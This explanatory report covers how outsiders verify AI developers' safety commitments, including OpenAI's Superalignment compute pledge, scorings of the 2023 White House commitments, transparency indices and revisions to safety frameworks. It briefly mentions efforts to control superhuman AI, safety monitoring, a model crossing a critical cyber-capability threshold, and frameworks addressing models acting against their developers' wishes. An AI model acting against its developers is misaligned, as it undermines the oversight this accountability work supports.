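# Verifying AI developers' governance commitments, and why developers accept or refuse verification

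## What makes a promise checkable, and what checking costs a firm

Companies that build artificial intelligence publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find, and sometimes hold back a release or limit training. The promises with the most at stake come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies made some of these promises to governments, including the voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Others appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

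Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a company kept such a promise because most of the evidence belongs to the company. Checking depends on how the company worded the promise and whether it lets anyone see the evidence, which it will do only if pressure, profit or law gives it a reason.

### Commitments, verification and verifiers

A governance commitment is a developer's stated promise about how it will build, test, secure, release or limit its AI systems. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, counts a sentence as a commitment if its grammatical subject is the company or a named internal role and its verb expresses a commitment. These verbs range from "will" and "must" to "may", "could" and "consider". Conditional promises and descriptions of current practice count, but reports of past tests do not. This rule is broad enough to include sentences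 that no company could break. For example, a firm that says it "may consider" an outside review has kept its word whether or not it considers one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses game theorists' stricter definition, under which an actor makes a commitment only when it binds itself, so that going back would be impossible or leave it worse off. Many governance commitments don't meet this definition and are closer to announcements. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through.

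Verification means using evidence the developer does not fully control to establish whether it kept a commitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and gives the example of verifying a figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Evidence outside the developer's full control matters because even when a company's own report is detailed and true, readers have only the company's word for it. Verification differs from evaluation, which measures what a model does. An evaluator might find that a model can help with cyberattacks without learning whether its developer ran the tests it had promised.

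The verifier is whoever does the checking, such as a researcher, an outside evaluator, an auditor or a regulator. It could also be a rival, since developers have their own reasons to want to know whether competitors are cutting corners.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

The question took roughly its present form in April 2020, in a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The report grew out of a workshop held a year earlier, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked at OpenAI. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little way to tell whether the organisations followed them.

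The report called for verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence either way. Its sample claims range from a developer's promise to follow the data usage protocols it has specified, which somebody with the right records could test, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which no records could settle. To make claims easier to test, Brundage and colleagues proposed institutional tools such as third-party audits, software tools such as audit trails, and hardware tools such as secure chips and precise accounting of computing power.

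They also gave a reason for developers themselves to want verification. A company that cannot see whether its rivals are being careful has reason to fear that they aren't, and therefore to cut its own precautions. States in arms control face the same problem, often with no higher authority to punish cheating.

According to the 2020 paper, verifiability is unlikely to be enough. Narrow properties are easier to verify than the broad ones the public cares about, such as safety. A verifiable claim may go unchecked because nobody demands a check. Even when a check proves a claim false, the people harmed may lack the power to force a correction.

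### Four conditions

A promise is checkable in practice when its terms are precise, a breach leaves evidence, a verifier can access that evidence, and a finding has consequences.

Companies often make imprecise claims even when they have strong reasons to choose their words carefully. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) sorted a selection of 1,000 claims from companies going public. Readers could verify 28.2% directly and 57.1% only indirectly, and the remaining 14.7% were aspirations. These categories describe how a claim could be checked, not whether the evidence exists, so outsiders may be able to settle a smaller share. AI companies' promises are also imprecise, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) ends by calling for clearer definitions and public verification.

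A company can break even a precise promise without leaving a trace. If a developer promises to publish a test report with every new model, anyone can see when one is missing. But if it promises that senior staff will think hard about the risks before each release, and they don't, there may be nothing to find. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an index that scores AI providers on their governance practices, deals with this by crediting only practices that leave public, auditable traces. A statement of commitment earns nothing unless it is backed by statistics, methods or changes. The drawback of this strict approach is that a company that does careful work but records it privately scores no better than one that does none.

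Much of the useful evidence is private, so access needs its own condition. Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues in 2026. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The 2020 report accepted that companies have good reason to protect commercial secrets, personal data and systems that others might misuse, and objected only when those concerns led them to evade scrutiny. It proposed that an auditor see the private material and publish a conclusion.

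Breaking a promise must also have consequences, which is the condition people most easily forget. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor of AI systems whose customer finds it hard to switch to another. The customer monitors less, so little evidence of harm comes to light, and a regulator who can act only on evidence gives the vendor too little reason to reduce the harm. The paper concludes that accountability needs "both verifiability and power to act on what is verified". An earlier paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), models developers in a race who can choose whether to enter an agreement to act safely. Peers or an institution punish those who enter and then break it. This arrangement gave socially good outcomes in every short-race scenario considered, but the pledge depends on the punishment to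 be effective.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

A well-known OpenAI promise shows what happens when all four conditions are weak. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that, over the next four years, it would spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on the problem. Compute means computing power, chiefly time on the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

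OpenAI's pledge gave a percentage and a deadline, but nobody outside could turn the 20% into a quantity because OpenAI never said how much compute it had secured. Nor did it say whether "secured" covered chips already running, chips on order or cloud capacity under contract. Press accounts made the base even less clear. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. OpenAI's own wording fixed the base at July 2023. The difference is very large for a fast-growing company. If its compute grew tenfold, a fifth of the old stock would be a fiftieth of the new.

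The timing was just as unclear. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that staff never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. As an invented example, suppose the compute secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of work a year. OpenAI would then have had to provide 20 units in the first year, 5, or as little as 1, depending on the reading. If the team received 2 units, that would be 90% less than the first reading required, but more than the 1 unit that could satisfy the third.

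The announcement also gave no rule for deciding what counted towards the 20%. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so safety work elsewhere in the company might count too.

Only people inside OpenAI could see the records. The team drew its computing power from an internal budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets. Employees who knew the figures also had reason to keep quiet, because departing staff had to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity for criticising the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

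Outsiders got their information from a leak. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, cited about six people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. All of them spoke anonymously. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One source disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, but agreed that there was one. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

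This is good evidence that the team got much less compute than a reader of the announcement would have expected. It is harder to establish that OpenAI broke the literal promise, and the company could dispute the charge on several grounds. Fewer than eleven months of the four years had passed, the sources described one team's budget, not the whole company's effort, and on the back-loaded reading most of the compute was not yet due.

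The consequences were also slight. OpenAI had attached no penalty to the pledge, and the damage was to its reputation. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved the researchers into its broader research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes examined the change with some sympathy but granted that critics had grounds for doubt.

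Three years before the pledge, Brundage and colleagues pointed out that the industry had no standard way to measure compute use, and asked at least one laboratory to account for a single project in great detail. They thought such figures would help employees as well as auditors, which fits the complaint that the team itself did not know how to count its share. Companies still publish their own compute figures. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new monitoring added about 20% compute overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

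### What a firm gives up

OpenAI could have made its promise checkable, for example by committing to use a stated number of chip-hours on a published list of projects by July 2027, with an outside accountant certifying the count each year. A company would understandably hesitate to sign such a commitment.

The accountant's work would take time, and this delay is the most visible drawback of verification. Better checks take longer because a careful auditor takes fewer of the company's statements on trust. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that such reviews can take substantial time and money. The delay probably hurts a frontier developer more than the fee does. Safety staff can already face pressure to approve a model early to meet a launch date, and a company would find it harder to rush an outside auditor.

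The list of projects would also reduce the company's flexibility, meaning its freedom to change or reinterpret a promise after making it. Frontier developers have had a great deal of this freedom. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that laboratories design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks these address, choose the criteria and revise the result unilaterally. Some of that freedom is useful. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to change substantially, and a fixed list might have committed computing power to work that no longer looked promising. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a firm has revised a promise for good reason or backed away from it.

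A certified count would have settled whether OpenAI delivered. Verification of this kind removes a firm's deniability, which is its ability to dispute that it broke a promise when no outsider has the evidence. Deniability is most valuable to a firm that has broken its promises, but an honest firm also loses something by giving it up, because a reviewer can make mistakes and a wrong finding still damages a reputation.

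Finally, disclosing the number of chip-hours would have shown competitors how much computing power OpenAI had. The risk of exposing secrets is the drawback that can deter even a company with no wrongdoing to hide. A verifier may need to see training methods or security arrangements, and every additional person who sees them could leak them.

A leak is not even necessary, because the finding itself can be informative. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, builds a model in which a laboratory holds verifiable evidence that its work has produced a dangerous capability. It can warn the public, so that defenders can prepare, or stay silent. Dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. The laboratory warns when

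k ≤ b − K × x

where k is the cost of preparing the warning, b is the benefit of giving it, K is the loss if the rival speeds up, and x is the probability that the warning makes it do so. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead. Put in invented values, with b at 2.8 and x at one half. A laboratory that would lose 4 to a faster rival will spend at most 0.8 on a warning, while one that would lose only 2 will spend up to 1.8. The more advanced laboratory stays silent more often, though its evidence is just as sound.

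Ding's model concerns warnings about hazards, but extending it to broken promises seems reasonable, because a firm that turns a verifier away may also be protecting a lead. Public records do not show how large the effect is in practice. Ding discusses Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and concedes that public records cannot establish whether the news changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that rivals respond to hints of progress in general. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

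Careful design can reduce the risk that checking exposes a firm's secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report sensitive matters to governments but not to competitors, and that reports to other developers omit the name of the company concerned. Companies in many industries already show confidential material to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms.

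### What a firm gains, and when it accepts

A firm can weigh these costs against some benefits. Large customers and government agencies may buy more readily from a firm if an independent party has confirmed its claims, and investors and insurers may offer it better terms. If a model later causes harm, a record of outside checks helps the firm argue in court that it took reasonable care, which lowers its expected liability. A firm that accepts checks can also argue to legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary, though they may not agree.

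In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues make a commercial case for verification. Without it, they argue, a careful developer pays for its precautions while a careless one makes the same claims and spends less. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries, not on measured gains to AI companies. They also acknowledge that it does not apply to every developer. Some have little interest in selling to businesses, or in releasing products at all, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

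A firm will accept verification when

gains + expected penalty for refusing > delay + lost flexibility + lost deniability + exposed secrets

The expected penalty is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The loss can come from a law, a lost contract or a public scandal.

An example with invented units illustrates the condition. Any firm gains 10 from verification and faces no penalty for refusing. A firm that keeps its promises loses 2 from delay, 2 from reduced flexibility, 3 from reduced secrecy and 1 from reduced deniability. Its losses total 8, less than the gain, so it accepts. A firm that breaks its promises has the same losses except that reduced deniability takes away 8, because the verifier would find the breach. Its losses total 15, so it refuses. Outsiders who understand these sums can treat a refusal as a sign of a broken promise, whatever they believed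 about the firm beforehand.

If the harm from lost secrecy is 7 instead of 3, perhaps because the check would reveal a technical lead, the totals rise to 12 and 19, and both kinds of firm refuse. An outsider who thought the two kinds equally likely still thinks so after hearing the refusal.

| Invented case | Gain plus expected penalty | Costs if the firm keeps its promises | Costs if the firm breaks them | Who accepts |
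|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy costs 3, no penalty | 10 | 8 | 15 | Only the firm that keeps its promises |
| Secrecy costs 7, no penalty | 10 | 12 | 19 | Neither |
| Secrecy costs 7, expected penalty of 6 | 16 | 12 | 19 | Only the firm that keeps its promises |
| Secrecy costs 7, expected penalty of 10 | 20 | 12 | 19 | Both |

An expected penalty of 6 for refusing verification, such as a three-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth 20, is enough to make the firm that keeps its promises accept again. The firm that breaks its promises refuses until the penalty exceeds 9. Above that level both firms accept, so outsiders can no longer tell them apart by whether they accept and must rely on what the verifier finds.

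With no penalty for refusing, the firm that keeps its promises accepts verification again once the cost of exposing its secrets falls below 5. The firm that breaks its promises would refuse even if that cost were zero, because its other costs come to 12. Better confidentiality can therefore make refusal a sign of broken promises again, but a penalty is needed to get the firm that most needs checking to accept verification.

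The sums also depend on the check being good enough to find a breach. Suppose a firm that breaks its promises again loses 3 in secrecy, but the verifier catches only one breach in four, so the firm expects to lose about 2 in deniability instead of 8. Its total falls to 9, less than the gain of 10, and it accepts. A weak check can therefore attract the same firms as a strong one, as well as firms that break their promises, and customers who see only that a firm agreed to an audit cannot tell which kind it is.

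## The 2023 White House commitments, scored from public evidence

In July 2023, the same month as OpenAI's compute pledge, seven companies made a set of promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who steals a copy can run it. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish each model's capabilities and limitations,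 to research risks to society, and to support using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House document was three pages long and didn't specify how to judge whether a company had done enough. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The Biden administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The commitments were still in place when it left office in January 2025, but no one was responsible for enforcing them. Companies that signed therefore gave up very little flexibility and could still deny breaking the commitments. A newer White House accord does involve outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that frontier developers have until 31 December 2026 to hire safety auditors.

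### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, used public documents to assess whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 if they didn't, which produced 480 scores in total.

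The researchers counted only what each company had published itself by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, security policies and blog posts. They excluded leaks, press coverage and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score. Fortune's reporting on the Superalignment team therefore could not have affected OpenAI's score.

Two researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The full group settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. They published a reason for every score, so companies and critics can dispute it.

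### One indicator, from promise to score

As part of the commitment on model weights, companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", which looks for employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. Under the White House text, the programme should match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

The researchers scored this commitment by asking whether the company ran an insider threat programme that covered its models or AI services. They left out "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, neither of which an outsider could judge from public documents.

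Anthropic scored 1 because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicated it had an insider risk programme. OpenAI scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one, and Google scored 0 because nothing clearly showed it had one for its Gemini models. Meta had stated an intention to detect insider threats, but this was not enough to score 1. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce offer related security services to customers, but scored 0 because they did not clearly disclose using them on their own AI. Palantir scored 1 by default because the researchers did not believe it was a frontier developer.

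Anthropic's mark thus depends on a policy that Anthropic wrote. The researchers never saw the programme and couldn't tell whether it would catch anyone. Google's 0 is also weak evidence, because a company of its size probably does something to detect theft by insiders, and one published sentence about Gemini might have been enough for the mark.

### Who scored well, and on what

OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 marks, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average score was 53.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

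| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better fit how the first group already did business. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. These are largely the same finding, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Forum membership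 also directly earned a company two marks under information sharing, but that accounts for less than 7 of the about 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

The high average for marking AI-generated content is misleading. Eight of the 16 companies received full marks because they made no audio or images. Four of Cohere's 13 marks came this way. The other eight companies, to which the commitment applied, still averaged about 84%.

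Default marks also affect the lowest average score, for weight security, which the paper gives as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Companies earned 8 of the 48 available marks (17%) from published evidence, and Palantir's three default marks raise the total to 11 (22.9%). By either figure, companies had published very little about how they protect their model weights.

### Non-disclosure and non-compliance

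A company scores 0 if it does not run a promised security programme, but also if it runs one and publishes nothing about it. The score therefore does not distinguish failing to comply from failing to disclose, and companies never promised disclosure for most of the eight commitments. The researchers acknowledge this and add that companies may have security reasons for not publishing.

A score of 0 is weaker evidence that a company lacks a practice when companies that follow the practice rarely publish it. Suppose that 60 companies in 100 run an insider threat programme but only 12 of them mention it in public. The other 88 companies score 0, and 48 of those have the programme. A company that scores 0 is then about 55% likely to have one, only slightly less than the 60% an outsider would have assumed before seeing any scores.

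Rewards for reporting flaws are different because companies have to publicize them to attract reports from outsiders. Suppose 60 of 100 companies offer a reward and 57 of them advertise it. Of the 43 companies that score 0, only three (7%) have a scheme. Half of the 16 signatories scored 0 on this whole commitment, which is better evidence of broken promises than the lower scores on weight security. It isn't proof, though, since a company can have a scheme without earning a mark. Cohere, for example, had an invitation-only scheme but had published too little about it.

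For public reporting, the distinction mostly disappears, because a company that promised to publish something and did not has broken its promise. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven marks. OpenAI missed two, for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Some zeros still depend on how the researchers interpreted the text. Microsoft, for example, published safety tests of its Phi-4 model but scored 0 for safety evaluations because the tests did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

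High scores have weaknesses too. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against the promise. Meta, for example, earned the mark for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies also earned the mark for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

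Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. Commitments should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should be tailored to particular companies or to their role in the industry, because a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. The researchers ran into this problem when scoring weight security. Palantir received its marks by default, while Scale AI, which they scored on a system for military planning, received none. Commitments should also allow public verification, for instance by requiring each company to report, six months after signing, what it had done for each promise.

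Anthropic already had a web page matching its commitments to its actions, which the researchers recommend as a model. Reports like this would make it harder for companies to justify not disclosing what they have done, but the information would still be self-reported.

### Two other public scorings

Klyman and Bommasani also worked on a broader annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The index measures disclosure, not whether companies kept their promises, so a low score is much easier to interpret than one in the White House study. Companies can submit their own reports and discuss the results. Seven submitted reports for 2025, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

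The index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last with 14. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI lost 14 and Amazon lost 2.

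A company's rank depends heavily on what the scorers ask. IBM scored 53% on the White House commitments but led the 2025 index with 95. OpenAI came first in the White House study, but in the 2025 index it came second to last among the six companies included in all three editions.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more weight to conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. The evidence included public documents, standard safety test results and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the average grades, so readers can see the evidence behind a grade but can't retrace how the experts reached it.

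Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the Winter 2025 edition, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, and only Meta's had risen. The two editions are fairly comparable because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over, but the two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, may have changed some grades.

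The companies have partly cooperated. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered the winter survey, the first time they had taken part. Five companies again answered in summer: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores the survey can lose credit.

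### Whether scoring changed what companies do

Public scoring requires little from a company. Researchers can do it without the company's consent, so it doesn't delay releases. A company that fills in a survey or a report spends some staff time and chooses what to reveal. Even after a bad score, a company can reply that it follows the practice privately.

There is good evidence that scoring has changed what companies disclose. In 2024 the Transparency Index began asking companies for reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of it appeared in documents written for the index, which almost certainly prompted the disclosures. Some of the information was easy to provide, such as several companies' explanations that they had used no human labour to create training data. The AI21 Labs case also shows that a company can stop publishing figures a year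 after disclosing them.

Pressure seems to work mainly on companies that fear coming last. Wan and colleagues point out that the five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored in the middle. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. That would fit with business customers rewarding openness, though the index does not test this.

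Evidence that scoring has improved conduct is much weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges in their safety frameworks to pause development on their own if a model approaches dangerous limits. All four had already been graded in an earlier edition of the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. The companies might have retreated further without the index, but nobody can observe that. Improvements are also hard to attribute to the index. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but deadlines under American and European law were approaching at the time.

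Showing that the White House study changed a company's conduct would require the company's internal records. If a company scored 0 for insider threat detection, persuasive records would show that it had no programme covering its models before the study came out, that it set one up afterwards, and that its managers gave the score as a reason. It would also help to know that similar companies outside the study did not do the same at that time. Repeating the study from public documents could not settle the question, because the score would rise from 0 to 1 whether the company had built a new programme or merely published a sentence about an old one.

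## Safety frameworks that companies write and revise themselves

A safety framework gives outsiders more to check than the White House commitments did, because the company states in advance what it will test for and how it will respond to the results. But the same company writes the framework, applies it and can change it.

Most current frameworks follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

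Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had done so. Six others had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute reported in its Summer 2026 index that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none.

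The Seoul summit probably got more companies to put their plans in writing. Siméon Campos, who runs the French risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, recalled in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that companies initially had not done that.

### Following one threshold

In a safety framework, a company names a risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and sets the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. It tests whether the model has reached that threshold and specifies the safeguards such a model needs. Managers then decide whether to go ahead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards fell short.

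OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability, including cybersecurity, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each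 step.

| Step | What OpenAI made public | What outsiders had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cybersecurity is one of three tracked areas | That no risk left out of the framework mattered more |
| Threshold | A description in words | That OpenAI applied the description consistently |
| Test | Its conclusion and its account of the evidence | That the tests drew out the model's full ability |
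| Safeguard | The protections it added | That they work as well as OpenAI reports |
| Decision | The Critical designation and plans for a guarded release | That managers followed the internal safety advice |

The date Astra crossed the threshold matters because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and only OpenAI could know that date. If Astra had reached the threshold in June, outsiders could not have told whether it went without the required safeguards for two months. Tests by outsiders may also come too late to help. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of an earlier model finished only after a period of broad internal use.

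OpenAI's final decisions are also hard to check. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, and they can act without the group. A board committee can review their decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and outsiders could not determine which account was correct (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

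The safeguard rule also leaves room for judgement. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, points out that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. Two people could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

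### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined how much the 12 published frameworks commit companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

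Each company received a score between 0% and 100% on every criterion, for 780 scores in all. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, two more reviewed every score, and the team published its reasons and the passages it relied on. One criterion is that a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, mostly because they used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe.

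The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion.

| Company | Score | Points below the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 20 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 21 |
| G42 | 24% | 30 |
| Meta | 21% | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 34 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 36 |
| Amazon | 18% | 36 |
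| xAI | 16% | 38 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 38 |
| Magic | 11% | 43 |
| Naver | 10% | 44 |
| Cohere | 8% | 46 |

The composite shows that companies could write better promises. It beat the median company by the most on internal responsibility, scoring 75% against 20%. Boards, risk officers and auditors already do this work in other industries, so AI companies have examples to copy. The composite scored only 39% on analysing risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do that well.

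But 54% probably overstates what one company could achieve. Scoring involves judgement, so taking the highest of 12 scores on every criterion also selects the most generous judgements. On 16 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and the researchers acknowledge that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

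The scores measure what companies promise, not whether they keep those promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for companies' internal planning than for holding companies accountable.

### Old and new wording

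Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers compared the versions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also replaced important promises.

| Company and subject | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, when AI speeds up AI research dangerously | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
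| Google DeepMind, its argument that a model is safe | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, telling law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| OpenAI, releasing risky models | No release above "medium risk" | Release with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
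| Anthropic, stopping on its own | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Consider a pause, depending on competitors |

Most of these changes make a breach harder to prove. An outsider with the right records could have tested whether AI had doubled the pace of Google's research, but there is no agreed test for the new wording, "substantially". Waiting a week to call the police would have broken xAI's old promise but would not break its new one.

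OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about it, and that some praised its clearer risk categories. ailabwatch thought it was clearly better than the previous version but still totally inadequate. It saw an improvement partly because the revision dealt more fully with models acting against their developers' wishes inside the company.

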